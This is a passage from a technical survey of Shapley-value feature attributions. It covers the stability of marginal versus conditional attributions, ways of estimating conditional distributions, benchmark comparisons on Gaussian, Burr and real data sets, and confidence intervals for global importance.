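The guarantee with the better constant holds only on average. If two models' predictions differ sharply for only one applicant in 10,000, the root-mean-square gap is small, but that applicant's attributions may change completely.

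Miroshnikov and colleagues also show that if the outcome equals $f(X)$ plus noise that is independent of the features, the model's conditional attributions equal those of the outcome. All accurate models therefore have similar conditional attributions. This is reassuring for someone studying the data, but an auditor cannot use these attributions to find out which of two nearly identical features a model uses, because they would be almost the same either way.

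### Overlap

Marginal attributions also have a bound, but with a different average. Miroshnikov and colleagues replace the data distribution $P$ with the mixture

$$\tilde P = \frac{1}{2^d} \sum_{S \subseteq D} P_{X_S} \otimes P_{X_{\bar S}},$$

where $\otimes$ means that the two groups of features are drawn independently of each other. To sample from $\tilde P$, take two data points at random and toss a coin for each feature to decide which point supplies its value. These are the recombined inputs on which marginal removal runs the model. The root-mean-square change in any one marginal attribution is at most a constant times the root-mean-square gap between the models under $\tilde P$. For the Shapley value, their formula gives a constant of 2 with two features and about 6.9 with ten.

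The gap under $\tilde P$ is usually unknown, because test data come from $P$. The conclusions one can draw from test data depend on overlap, the condition that every region with positive probability under $\tilde P$ also has positive probability under $P$. Without overlap, two models can agree on all real data and still have different marginal attributions, so a model's behaviour on the data does not determine its attributions.

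Suppose 20 per cent of a bank's applicants have low incomes and 30 per cent have high debts, but nobody has both. Two models give the same predictions except for that missing combination, where the second predicts a default probability 50 percentage points higher. For an applicant with a low income, the marginal value $v(\{\text{income}\})$ is $0.3 \times 50 = 15$ points higher under the second model, and the values of the other three feature subsets are the same. The marginal attribution of income is therefore 7.5 points higher and that of debt 7.5 points lower, although the two models give the same prediction for every real applicant. Miroshnikov and colleagues build the same kind of example in which one feature equals a continuous function of another plus bounded noise.

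Overlap makes marginal attributions well-defined, but it doesn't limit how fast they change. Theorem 3.3 of Miroshnikov and colleagues shows that no finite constant relates the change in attributions to the gap on real data if, for some pair of features,

$$\sup_{A, B}\; \frac{P(X_i \in A)\,P(X_j \in B)}{P(X_i \in A,\; X_j \in B)}\,\bigl(P(X_i \in A) + P(X_j \in B)\bigr) = \infty,$$

where the supremum covers all combinations that occur with positive probability. The fraction is large when a combination is much rarer in the data than it would be if the features were independent.

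Gaussian features satisfy this condition at any nonzero correlation. To see this for $\rho > 0$, let $A$ be the event $x_1 > a$ and $B$ the event $x_2 < 0$. As $a$ grows, negative values of $x_2$ become rarer among the points in $A$, but their overall share stays at one half.

At $\rho = 0.8$ and $a = 3$, only about 16 data points in a billion have $x_1 > 3$ and $x_2 < 0$. Raising the model's output by 1 only for those points would go unnoticed in any test. But marginal attribution draws $x_2$ independently of $x_1$, and half of the draws are negative. For the roughly one in 740 points with $x_1 > 3$, the attribution therefore rises by 0.25 for feature 1 and falls by 0.25 for feature 2. In root mean square, the attributions change about 100 times as much as the predictions.

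Stability holds whenever the density of $\tilde P$ never exceeds some fixed multiple of the data density. Independent features satisfy this condition with a multiple of 1, because recombining them leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

### Two Gaussian examples

Two further examples from Miroshnikov and colleagues use linear models and a pair of near-copies, $X_1 = Z + \varepsilon_1$ and $X_2 = Z + \varepsilon_2$. Here $Z$ is a standard Gaussian variable, and the independent noise terms have standard deviation $\delta$. (The paper writes the noise as $\mathcal N(0, \delta)$, which many readers would take to mean a variance of $\delta$, but its results hold only if $\delta$ is the standard deviation.)

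In Example 3.2 there is also an independent third feature, and the models are

$$f_\alpha(x) = (1+\alpha)\,x_1 + (1-\alpha)\,x_2 + x_3, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

Two of these models differ by $(\alpha - \beta)(x_1 - x_2)$, which has root mean square $\sqrt2\,\delta\,|\alpha - \beta|$. With $\delta = 0.1$, the root mean square difference between the models at the two ends of the range is only 0.14, while their predictions have a standard deviation of about 2.2. The table gives the attributions of the near-copies when $x_1 = x_2 = 1$.

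| Model | Marginal $(\phi_1, \phi_2)$ | Conditional $(\phi_1, \phi_2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0$ | $(1, 1)$ | $(1, 1)$ |
| $\alpha = 1$ | $(2, 0)$ | $(1.01, 0.99)$ |

As $\delta$ shrinks, the models become indistinguishable on the data, but their marginal attributions stay just as far apart. This matters in practice because many models often fit the same data about equally well, and retraining may replace one with another.

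The two marginal attributions add up to 2 in both rows, so only the split between the two features is unstable. More generally, Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that if the groups of features are independent of one another and the Shapley formula treats each group as a single feature, the marginal and conditional values are equal. The marginal attributions are then as stable as the conditional ones.

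In Example 3.3, the marginal attributions grow and the predictions vanish as $\delta$ shrinks. The model is $f(x) = (x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt\delta$. Its predictions have variance $2\delta$, because $Z$ cancels and only the noise remains. $Z$ does not cancel in the marginal attributions, which are $x_1/\sqrt\delta$ and $-x_2/\sqrt\delta$, so their mean squares add up to about $2/\delta$. At $\delta = 0.01$, the predictions have a root mean square of 0.14, and the two marginal attributions together have one of 14. The conditional version gives each feature about half of the prediction, and the two attributions together have a root mean square of 0.10.

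### Low-density regions

Conditional attributions are not immune to rarely seen inputs either, as Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, point out. They call a value function robust if some finite $T$ satisfies

$$\max_x\, |f(x) - f'(x)|\,p(x) \le \varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad |v_f(S) - v_{f'}(S)| \le T\varepsilon$$

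for every pair of models, where $p$ is the data density. The models may differ greatly where the density is low. Baseline and conditional values both fail this test.

Their counterexample has two independent standard Gaussian features and the model $f = x_1$. A second model adds a constant to $f$ when $x_2$ takes one unusual value. A single value has probability zero, so conditional expectations there are arbitrary, but the argument works with a narrow interval instead. Let $f'$ add 1 to $f$ when $x_2$ is between 3.99 and 4.01. The density-weighted gap between the models is below 0.00006, yet at an input with $x_2 = 4$ the conditional $v(\{2\})$ rises by 1.

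This is consistent with the earlier results. The strip lies in the support, so $G(\mathcal X) = 1$, and it contains about three data points in a million, so the average change is tiny. The prediction for the explained input has also risen by 1, so any attributions that add up to the prediction minus the mean prediction have to change. The definition therefore excludes every value function with $v(D) = f(x)$.

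It is also very permissive when there are many features. The density of ten independent standard Gaussian features peaks at about 0.0001, so two classifiers that disagree completely on every input would have a weighted gap of at most about 0.0001.

Yeh and colleagues' experiment is more worrying for users of conditional attributions. They trained networks on census data to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars, and compared two that agreed on over 99 per cent of test cases but behaved differently where data were sparse. The attribution for sex fell sharply under baseline and marginal removal, and by more than half under two estimates of the conditional version.

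Those estimates may account for much of the fall. One came from a separate network trained to predict $v(S)$, and that network was altered instead of the model. The other weighted random draws by an estimated density that was kept above a minimum for numerical reasons, so implausible inputs always had some weight. The result is better evidence about conditional attributions as people compute them than about the exact conditional value.

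### Weighting by density

Yeh and colleagues propose a value function that does meet their definition. With a baseline $b$, it is

$$v(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar S})\; p(x_S, b_{\bar S}),$$

the baseline value multiplied by the density of the completed input. Replacing $f$ with $f'$ changes it by at most the density-weighted gap, so $T = 1$. They prove that no other function satisfies their axioms, which include linearity in both $f$ and $p$ and independence from any feature that affects neither. A second version averages over many baselines.

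If those baselines are uniformly distributed, the averaged version is proportional to the conditional value multiplied by $p(x_S)$. The conditional value divides by $p(x_S)$, which turns the weighted sum into an average prediction but magnifies the model's behavior where $x_S$ is rare. Omitting the division makes $v(S)$ robust to model changes there, but $v(S)$ is no longer a prediction.

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, 2023) object that the resulting attributions explain the product $f \cdot p$ of the model and the data density instead of $f$. Their example has two independent standard Gaussian features and the model $f = \exp(x_1^2/2)$. The density contains the factor $\exp(-x_1^2/2)$, which cancels the model, so the product depends only on $x_2$. The prediction rises from 1 at the baseline $(0,0)$ to 1.65 at $(1,1)$, but feature 1, the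 only one the model uses, receives 0, and feature 2 receives about −0.06. Even a constant model would have nonzero attributions, because the density varies.

An image test by Yeh and colleagues gave a similar result. They removed pixels from highest to lowest attribution and measured the area under the curve of the model's output. A smaller area means the ranking found more influential pixels. The area was 0.504 for baseline removal, 0.549 for the density-weighted version and 0.556 for the conditional one. The density-weighted version did best only when they measured the output multiplied by the density.

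### Restricting the model to a region

Taufiq and colleagues' own method, ManifoldShap, keeps the marginal draws but discards completed inputs that fall outside a chosen region $\mathcal Z$:

$$v(S) = \frac{\mathbb E\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\,\mathbf 1\{(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \in \mathcal Z\}\bigr]}{P\bigl((x_S, X_{\bar S}) \in \mathcal Z\bigr)}.$$

This form is for the marginal version. Their general definition also allows for causal effects among the features. The region might contain all inputs whose density exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$, or it might be the smallest region that holds 99.9 per cent of the data. In practice, a classifier learns to recognize the region.

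If two models differ by at most $\eta$ on $\mathcal Z$, their values $v(S)$ differ by at most $\eta$, regardless of their outputs elsewhere. With the density threshold, the method also satisfies Yeh and colleagues' definition, with $T = 1/\varepsilon$. Taufiq and colleagues show that the marginal, conditional and density-weighted versions all lack the first guarantee, but their proof for the marginal and conditional versions allows the second model's output to grow without limit outside $\mathcal Z$. For classifiers, Lemma 4 bounds the effect of differences outside $\mathcal Z$ by the probability of leaving $\mathcal Z$.

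ManifoldShap gives up some of the marginal version's properties in return. Its attributions add up to $f(x)$ minus the mean prediction inside $\mathcal Z$, rather than minus the overall mean. A feature the model ignores is guaranteed an attribution of zero only if $\mathcal Z$ is a box, with a separate range for each feature, but the high-density region of correlated features is not a box.

Taufiq and colleagues measured this problem with the model $f = x_1$ and two Gaussian features with correlation 0.85. They then changed the model outside a region containing 99.9 per cent of the data and counted for how many of 500 inputs the unused feature 2 had a larger absolute attribution than feature 1.

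| Value function | Original model | Changed model |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0% | over 50% |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | about 10% |
| Density-weighted, averaged | about 20% | above ManifoldShap |
| Conditional | over 30% | above ManifoldShap |

The formula for two Gaussian features gives an exact conditional figure of 32 per cent for the original model. This counts as an error only because the test uses the original model's marginal attributions as the ground truth. The rise from 4 to 10 per cent is more surprising, since ManifoldShap should ignore changes outside its region. Presumably that region did not quite match the one where the model was left unchanged.

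The results also depend on how closely the region follows the data. Take $f = x_1$ again, with $\rho = 0.99$, and let $\mathcal Z$ be the band where $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ by less than 0.3, which contains about 97 per cent of the data. At $(1,1)$, observing $x_2$ restricts the draws of $x_1$ to between 0.7 and 1.3, with a mean of 0.97. The attributions are $(0.51, 0.49)$, almost the same as the conditional ones and far from the marginal $(1, 0)$. A wider band would move them towards the marginal values but would also admit inputs that the data hardly constrain. If the two features were exact copies, the support would be a line that marginal draws hit with probability zero, so ManifoldShap restricted to that line would be undefined.

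## Estimating the conditional distribution

The guarantees for conditional attributions assume that the distribution of the unobserved features given $x_S$ is known. With real data, it has to be estimated, and each subset $S$ has its own conditional distribution. For eight features, that means 254 distributions, not counting the empty and full subsets. Every estimator assumes something about how the features depend on one another to make this manageable.

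### The Gaussian method

The simplest method that Aas and colleagues propose assumes that the features are jointly Gaussian. It computes $v(S)$ for one input in four steps:

1. Estimate the mean vector and covariance matrix by the sample mean and sample covariance of the training data.
2. Put these estimates and the observed values $x_S$ into the Gaussian conditioning formula, which gives the conditional mean and covariance of the unobserved features.
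3. Draw $K$ sets of unobserved values $u^{(1)}, \dots, u^{(K)}$ from the Gaussian with that mean and covariance.
4. Run the model on each completed input and take the average, $\hat v(S) = \frac1K \sum_k f(x_S, u^{(k)})$.

Suppose a bank's applicants have a mean income of 40,000 and a mean debt of 15,000, with standard deviations of 10,000 and 5,000 and a correlation of 0.6. Regressing debt on income then gives a coefficient of 0.3. For an applicant who earns 30,000, debt has a conditional mean of 12,000 and a conditional standard deviation of 4,000. If the model flags anyone whose debt exceeds half their income, about 23 per cent of debts drawn from this conditional distribution produce a flag, so $\hat v(\{\text{income}\}) \approx 0.23$. The marginal version draws debts from their marginal distribution instead, which gives 0.50.

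The Gaussian method needs little data. With eight features, it estimates only 44 parameters (8 means and 36 variances and covariances), which determine all 254 conditional distributions. But it assumes that every conditional mean is linear in $x_S$ and that every conditional covariance does not depend on the value of $x_S$.

### The Gaussian copula

The Gaussian method can draw inaccurate and even impossible values when features are skewed. Suppose log income and log debt are standardized Gaussian variables with correlation 0.8, and debt is measured in multiples of its median. For an applicant whose log income is two standard deviations below the mean, the true conditional mean debt is 0.24. The Gaussian method, even with the exact mean and covariance matrix, gives a mean of 0.57 and a standard deviation of 1.51, so about 35 per cent of the debts it draws are negative.

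Aas and colleagues' copula method keeps Gaussian dependence but gives each feature its own distribution. It replaces each value $x_j$ with $\Phi^{-1}(\hat F_j(x_j))$, where $\hat F_j(x_j)$ is the share of training values at or below $x_j$. It then applies the Gaussian method to the transformed values and converts the draws back with $\hat F_j^{-1}(\Phi(\cdot))$. In the income example, the transformation approximately recovers the logarithms, so the method's assumption holds. The method also never produces a negative debt, because the converted draws are values from the training data.

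The remaining assumption concerns the form of dependence between features. As *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* points out, a Gaussian copula treats jointly low and jointly high values symmetrically and makes joint extremes rare. Vine copulas, which combine simpler copulas for pairs of features, allow other forms of dependence. The next section covers a bound on the error from choosing the wrong copula.

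### Borrowing from neighbouring data points

Aas and colleagues' empirical method assumes no particular distribution. It takes the unobserved values from training points whose observed features resemble $x_S$, and gives closer points more weight. For training point $x^i$, the squared distance and the weight are

$$D_i^2 = \frac{(x_S - x^i_S)^\top\, \hat\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(x_S - x^i_S)}{|S|}, \qquad w_i = \exp\left(-\frac{D_i^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

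and the estimate is the weighted average

$$\hat v(S) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, f(x_S, x^i_{\bar S})}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

To run the model fewer times, the method keeps only the largest weights, for instance those that make up 90 per cent of the total.

The bandwidth $\sigma$ controls how much distant training points contribute to the estimate. When $\sigma$ is small, the estimate relies on a few close points and is noisy. Increasing $\sigma$ gives distant points more weight, and the estimate approaches the marginal value as $\sigma$ grows without limit. Aas and colleagues either fix $\sigma$ at 0.1 or choose it with a corrected version of the Akaike information criterion. They can use this criterion because the estimate, with all training points included, is the same as the Nadaraya–Watson regression estimator.

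The method works only if the conditional distribution varies slowly with $x_S$. A neighbour's unobserved values come from the distribution given $x^i_S$, whereas the calculation needs the distribution given $x_S$. The model still receives the correct $x_S$, so the error has the same form as the second part of the split behind Lemma 2, in which only the distribution changes. If the model has Lipschitz constant $L$ and its outputs span a range $R$, the expected error from one neighbour is therefore at most

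$$\min(LK,\; RM)\;\lVert x^i_S - x_S \rVert_2,$$

where $K$ and $M$ are the Wasserstein and total-variation smoothness constants. With a fixed bandwidth, the bias of the whole estimate is at most the weighted average of these bounds. The smoothness constants thus limit the estimation error as well as the instability of the exact attributions.

When the smoothness assumption fails, the empirical method can average across a jump in the data. In the earlier lender example, $v(\{\text{income}\})$ is 16 per cent just below the income threshold and 28 per cent just above it. If the neighbours come equally from both sides, the method estimates about 22 per cent for both applicants. The estimated attributions then look stable where the true ones jump, so a stability test on the estimates partly measures the estimator. The same concern applies to the autoencoder in the wine-quality test.

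Neighbours also become scarce as more features are observed. For an input at the mean of Gaussian features with any correlations, an average of 317 out of 2,000 training points lie within two bandwidths ($D_i \le 0.2$ when $\sigma = 0.1$) if one feature is observed, 21 if three are, and 0.16 if seven are. Aas and colleagues therefore use the empirical method for up to three observed features and a Gaussian or copula method for more.

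They tested this on ten features drawn from a generalized hyperbolic distribution, which is skewed and heavy-tailed but has known conditional distributions. The model was a set of boosted decision trees. The table gives the mean absolute error, the average of $|\hat\phi_j - \phi_j|$ over all features and test inputs.

| Estimator | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Marginal | 1.18 |
| Copula | 0.53 |
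| Gaussian | 0.38 |
| Empirical, $\sigma = 0.1$ | 0.31 |
| Empirical, then copula | 0.24 |
| Empirical, then Gaussian | 0.20 |

The copula method was less accurate than the plain Gaussian one even though the features were skewed. Giving each feature its correct distribution evidently does not help much if the assumed form of dependence between features is still wrong.

### Trees and autoencoders

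Conditional inference trees estimate the conditional distribution without assuming a parametric form. For each subset $S$ of observed features, the algorithm divides the range of $x_S$ into regions, using significance tests to find splits that separate different distributions of the unobserved features. To explain an input, it finds the region that contains $x_S$ and draws unobserved values from the training points there. This handles categorical features, but it treats the conditional distribution as constant within each region and needs a separate tree for every subset.

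A variational autoencoder with arbitrary conditioning needs only one network for all feature subsets. During training, the algorithm hides different sets of features, and the network learns to fill them in. In simulations by Olsen, Glad and colleagues (*Using Shapley Values and Variational Autoencoders to Explain Predictive Models*, 2021), this approach outperformed the existing methods in a wide range of settings, with both continuous and mixed features. The approach assumes that what the network learns from common feature combinations also holds for rare ones, which isn't guaranteed where data are sparse.

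### Direct regression

The Shapley formula needs only the average prediction given $x_S$, which an analyst can estimate without modelling the full conditional distribution. Of all functions of $x_S$, the conditional expectation predicts $f(X)$ with the smallest mean squared error. The analyst can therefore run the model on the training data and fit a regression that predicts its outputs from the features in $S$ alone. This method also runs $f$ only on real records, whereas sampling from a badly estimated distribution can produce inputs that never occur.

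The assumption now concerns the shape of $v(S)$ as a function of $x_S$. For a linear model and Gaussian features, $v(S)$ is exactly linear, so linear regression is ideal. But if $f = x_1x_2$ and the features are standardized with correlation $\rho$, then $v(\{1\}) = \rho x_1^2$, which no straight line fits.

Separate regression fits a different regression for each subset. Surrogate regression fits one regression for all subsets. It replaces the unobserved features with zeros and adds inputs that mark which features are missing. If every training point appears once with every subset, 1,000 points with eight features become 254,000 rows, and with 16 features they become more than 65 million.

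### Gaussian data as a benchmark

Measuring an estimator's error requires the true attributions, which are unknown for real data. With simulated Gaussian features, averaging the model's predictions over enough draws from the exact conditional distribution gives $v(S)$ to any precision. With 10,000 draws, for example, the standard error is 1 per cent of the standard deviation of the predictions being averaged.

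The comparative study uses eight standardized Gaussian features, where features $i$ and $j$ have correlation $\rho^{|i-j|}$ and $\rho$ is 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9. At $\rho = 0.9$, the correlations fall from 0.9 for neighbouring features to 0.48 for the first and last. Each experiment has 1,000 training points and 250 predictions to explain. The models range from a linear one to sums of cosines with interactions between pairs of features. The measure is again the mean absolute error of the attributions.

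For the linear model with correlated features, separate linear regression was the most accurate method, as expected given that $v(S)$ is exactly linear. When the model contained interactions, it did poorly, and the Gaussian method and its close relatives had the smallest errors at every nonzero $\rho$. Trees and autoencoders usually came next at low and moderate correlation. At $\rho = 0.9$, separate projection pursuit regression, which adds up smooth functions of weighted sums of features, was more accurate than both. Marginal draws did well at $\rho = 0$ but were often the least accurate at high correlation. The ranking hardly changed with 100 or 5,000 training points.

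The methods also differ greatly in speed. In one experiment with interactions at $\rho = 0.5$, the Gaussian method took 37 minutes to explain the 250 predictions, mostly because it ran a slow model nearly 16 million times. Separate projection pursuit regression took 100 seconds to train and then explained them all in about half a second.

Average errors don't show how difficult some inputs are. In the journal version, *A comparative study of methods for estimating model-agnostic Shapley value explanations* (Olsen and colleagues, 2024), the largest errors often occur for the same inputs regardless of the method. Many of these inputs lie at the edges of the data, where there are few training points for learning the dependence between features.

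*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* repeats one of the hardest experiments with TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. TabPFN takes the training data and the new inputs and predicts in one pass, so separate regression no longer requires training a model for every subset. TabPFN was the most accurate regression method at every $\rho$, and it was more accurate than the trees and autoencoders at $\rho = 0.5$ and $0.9$. The Gaussian methods had the smallest errors. A single version of the network took 64 seconds in total, while averaging over eight versions, the default, took 210 seconds and was almost equally accurate.

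The Gaussian method has a built-in advantage on this benchmark because it only has to estimate 44 numbers, while a tree or a network has to learn from the same 1,000 points that the conditional means are linear and the covariances constant. Regression has a smaller advantage, since the comparative study tuned the settings of many regression methods but not those of other types of method.

### The same tests with Burr-distributed features

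Both studies repeated their experiments with features from a multivariate Burr distribution, which is positive, skewed and heavy-tailed. Its conditional distributions are known exactly, so the true attributions can still be computed. The comparative study used six levels of dependence, with average correlations from 0.25 to 0.80.

Burr features violate the Gaussian method's assumption that the conditional standard deviation of one feature doesn't depend on the value of another. With the study's parameters, raising feature 1 from 0.5 to 1 raises both the conditional mean and the conditional standard deviation of feature 2 by 45 per cent.

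The copula method corrects each feature's distribution but not how often features take extreme values together. If one Burr feature is in its top fraction $q$, the probability that another is also in its top fraction $q$ approaches $2^{-\kappa}$ as $q$ shrinks, where $\kappa$ controls the strength of dependence. At $\kappa = 1$ this limit is 50 per cent, whereas under a Gaussian copula the probability approaches zero unless the features are perfectly correlated.

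In the comparative study, the Gaussian and copula methods no longer did best on these data. The method that assumes a Burr distribution was the most accurate, and the autoencoder was generally second. For models without interactions, some separate regressions did better than the autoencoder.

The Burr test has the same bias as the Gaussian one, but favours a different method. It still shows that the autoencoder does well without being given the right formula, which is more relevant to real data.

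### Scores on real data

For real data, the comparative study uses a score that does not require the true $v(S)$. For any estimate $\hat v(S)$ that uses only $x_S$,

$$\mathbb E\bigl(f(X) - \hat v(S)\bigr)^2 = \mathbb E\bigl(v(S) - \hat v(S)\bigr)^2 + \mathbb E\bigl(f(X) - v(S)\bigr)^2,$$

because $f(X) - v(S)$ has mean zero given $x_S$. The last term is the same for every estimator, so the estimator with the smallest left-hand side is the closest to the true value function. Averaging the left-hand side over subsets and test inputs gives the score $\text{MSE}_v$. It ranks estimators but does not show how far the best one is from the truth. Errors in $v$ can also cancel in the Shapley formula, although in the simulations the score and the attribution error ranked the methods similarly.

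The table gives scores for three data sets: the ages of abalone (a shellfish) predicted from seven body measurements, disease progression in diabetes patients, and the quality of red wines. The TabPFN row is for version 2 with separate regression and the eight-version average.

| Estimator | Abalone | Diabetes | Red wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 8.679 | 0.196 | 0.145 |
| Gaussian | 1.349 | 0.127 | 0.118 |
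| Copula | 1.223 | 0.127 | 0.107 |
| Burr | 5.640 | – | 0.202 |
| Empirical | 1.540 | 0.143 | 0.088 |
| Conditional trees | 1.393 | 0.158 | 0.102 |
| Autoencoder | 1.182 | 0.128 | 0.093 |
| Projection pursuit, separate | 1.169 | 0.126 | 0.129 |
| Random forest, separate | 1.239 | 0.143 | 0.071 |
| TabPFN, separate | 1.135 | 0.125 | 0.144 |

The gap between the marginal score and the best score in a column is a lower estimate of the error from ignoring dependence. The Gaussian method closes 97 per cent of that gap for the abalone and diabetes data, but only 36 per cent for the wine data. The diabetes features look roughly Gaussian. The abalone features do not, but their average correlation is 0.89, and linear conditional means apparently capture most of that dependence. On the wine data, the Burr method scored worse than the marginal method, although it had scored best on its own simulated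 data.

The wine model is a random forest, whose predictions change abruptly, and another random forest estimated its $v(S)$ best. The comparative study recommends matching the regression to the model in this way. The TabPFN study describes its method as only slightly worse than tree-based regression for models with such abrupt changes. This holds for its census data, where the scores are 0.029 and 0.026, but on the wine data this version of TabPFN closes about 1 per cent of the gap. The version also trained on real data does better, scoring 0.129.

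### Sampling error and distribution drift

*Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) divides the error in an attribution into two parts. Observation bias is the difference between the estimate and what the same method would give with unlimited data. Structural bias is the error that would remain even then. Despite its name, observation bias includes ordinary random error. More flexible methods tend to reduce structural bias but increase observation bias.

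Averaging over exact matches is an extreme case of observation bias. Sundararajan and Najmi showed that it credits irrelevant features when their values are unique in the data. The problem remains where data are sparse, even with a smoother estimator and a large data set. Zhao and colleagues added a pure noise feature drawn from $\mathcal N(0,1)$ for 99.9 per cent of records and from $\mathcal N(10,1)$ for the rest. A surrogate neural network trained on a full training set still gave the noise high importance when its value came from the rare group.

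Structural bias comes from assumptions that change the data distribution, a change they call distribution drift. To measure drift, they trained a classifier to distinguish real records from artificial ones, then applied it to inputs completed in four ways. The table shows the share of completed inputs that the classifier classified as unlike the data, and the total variation distance between its scores for real and completed inputs.

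| Source of replacement values | Bike rentals: share, distance | Census income: share, distance |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform distribution | 0.87, 0.87 | 0.90, 0.90 |
| Each feature drawn separately | 0.76, 0.77 | 0.69, 0.73 |
| Marginal distribution | 0.54, 0.58 | 0.45, 0.52 |
| Fixed baseline | 0.67, 0.70 | 0.76, 0.80 |

Passing inputs through a classifier cannot increase the total variation distance between their distributions. Apart from sampling error, the true drift is therefore at least as large as the distances measured on the classifier's outputs. Zhao and colleagues count the drift as an error because they want attributions that describe the data.

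They did not test the Gaussian method, but their division applies to it. The method has no structural bias on Gaussian data, which is why it performs best there. In the log-normal example above, the negative debts come entirely from structural bias, so collecting more records would not remove them.

### The shapr package and checks on the Gaussian assumption

The *shapr* package extends Kernel SHAP, which efficiently approximates Shapley values from a sample of subsets, to dependent features. Version 0.2.0, which the comparative study used, included the marginal, empirical, Gaussian, copula and conditional-tree estimators, with the autoencoder as an add-on. Releases since 2025 also include the autoencoder and both kinds of regression. Users can choose a different estimator for each number of observed features, so they can apply Aas and colleagues' combined method. The package also reports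 $\text{MSE}_v$.

Histograms are a sensible start for checking the Gaussian assumption, since strong skew or several peaks rule it out. But features can each look Gaussian without being jointly Gaussian. Regressing each feature on the others and plotting the residuals against the fitted values is more informative. If the assumption holds, the residuals show no curve and have the same spread at all fitted values. The squared distance $(x - \hat\mu)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(x - \hat\mu)$ gives a joint check. For eight Gaussian features, it should average about 8 and exceed 15.5 for about 5 per cent of records.

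These checks concern the features, whereas $\text{MSE}_v$ shows how much a wrong assumption matters for the model being explained. Users can compare the Gaussian method's score with a flexible estimator's on held-out data. A clearly higher Gaussian score, as for the red wines, is a reason to switch to the flexible estimator. In the earlier two-cluster example with $f = x_2$ and only $x_1$ observed, the Gaussian method scores 0.078 and the true conditional mean scores 0.040. The wrong assumption would therefore show up in the score even though almost no data lie between the clusters, because the Gaussian slope is also wrong inside the clusters.

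Zhao and colleagues' classifier can serve as a further check. One keeps the observed values of real records, fills in the rest with draws from the fitted conditional Gaussian, and trains a classifier to tell the results from untouched records. If the classifier does clearly better than chance on held-out records, the Gaussian fit is wrong. If it does not, that is weaker evidence that the fit is right, especially for rare inputs, which have little effect on the classifier's accuracy.

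## Confidence intervals and strongly correlated features

Each attribution explains a single prediction, so a bank that wants to know which features matter to its model overall needs to summarise the attributions over all applicants. It has to estimate that summary from a sample. A 95 per cent confidence interval around the estimate has correct coverage if, over repeated samples, 95 per cent of the intervals contain the true value.

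### Global importance

Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, define the value of a subset as the variance in the model's output that its features explain:

$$V(S) = \operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb E[f(X) \mid X_S]\bigr).$$

Applying the Shapley formula to $V$ gives each feature a global importance $\Psi_j$. The importances add up to the variance of $f(X)$. None is negative, because observing another feature never reduces the variance explained.

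$V(S)$ also equals the variance of $f(X)$ minus the mean squared error of predicting $f(X)$ from $x_S$. A feature's importance is therefore the average drop in squared error from adding it to the observed features. Gnasso (2026) estimates importance in this form in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*.

Because this importance uses the conditional version, it can be positive for a feature the model does not use. For $f = x_1$ and two standardized Gaussian features with correlation $\rho$, Owen and Prieur show that feature 2 has importance $\rho^2/2$. For $f = 2x_1$, the importances are four times as large, so at $\rho = 0.8$ feature 1 has importance 2.72 and feature 2 has 1.28. The marginal version gives 4 and 0, respectively.

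*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) studies a different summary, the average of $|\phi_j(X)|^p$ for marginal attributions. With $p = 1$ this is the mean absolute SHAP value that software commonly reports, and with $p = 2$ it is the mean square. These averages need not sum to the variance of $f(X)$. For $f = 2x_1 + x_2$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the mean squares are 4 and 1, while the variance is 8.6.

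### What a valid interval requires

The usual interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It has correct coverage in large samples if the estimate is approximately Gaussian, its bias is much smaller than the standard error, and the standard error includes every source of random variation.

The bias is difficult to control because the standard error shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, where $n$ is the number of records, while errors in flexible machine learning estimates usually shrink more slowly. The standard solution is an estimator in which those errors enter only as squares or products. An error of size $n^{-1/4}$ then adds a bias of size $n^{-1/2}$, so the bias becomes negligible relative to the standard error if the errors shrink slightly faster than $n^{-1/4}$. With 10,000 records, $n^{-1/4}$ is 0.1 and $n^{-1/2}$ is 0.01.

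For the mean squared SHAP value, the construction is short. Let $\hat\phi$ be the estimated attribution of a feature at $X$, and let $\psi$ be a noisy but unbiased version of the true attribution $\phi$, computed by recombining $X$ with one other record. Averaging $\hat\phi^2$ alone would carry over the error in $\hat\phi$ directly. Whitehouse and colleagues add a correction, $2\hat\phi(\psi - \hat\phi)$, and since $\psi$ averages to $\phi$,

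$$\mathbb E\bigl[\hat\phi^2 + 2\hat\phi(\psi - \hat\phi) \mid X\bigr] = \phi^2 - (\hat\phi - \phi)^2.$$

Only the square of the error remains.

### Assumptions for the marginal version

Whitehouse and colleagues explain the true regression function $\mu(x) = \mathbb E[Y \mid X = x]$ instead of a fixed model, so they also have to correct for errors in the estimate of $\mu$. Marginal attributions evaluate $\mu$ at recombined inputs, but outcomes $Y$ exist only for real ones. The second correction therefore reweights the prediction errors on real records by the density ratio

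$$\omega_S(x) = \frac{p(x_S)\,p(x_{\bar S})}{p(x)},$$

which is large where recombining features produces an input much more often than the data do.

This requires overlap, since a combination that never occurs in the data has no outcomes to reweight. It also requires very large weights to be sufficiently rare. Whitehouse and colleagues assume that $\mathbb E[\omega_S(X)^{2+\epsilon}]$ is finite for some $\epsilon > 0$, which they call a mild regularity condition.

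For Gaussian features it is not mild. With two features, the moment of order $q$ is the integral of $(p_1p_2)^q\,p^{1-q}$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the marginal densities. The integrand is the exponential of a quadratic form, and the integral is finite only if

$$q - \frac{q-1}{1-|\rho|} > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad |\rho| < \frac1q.$$

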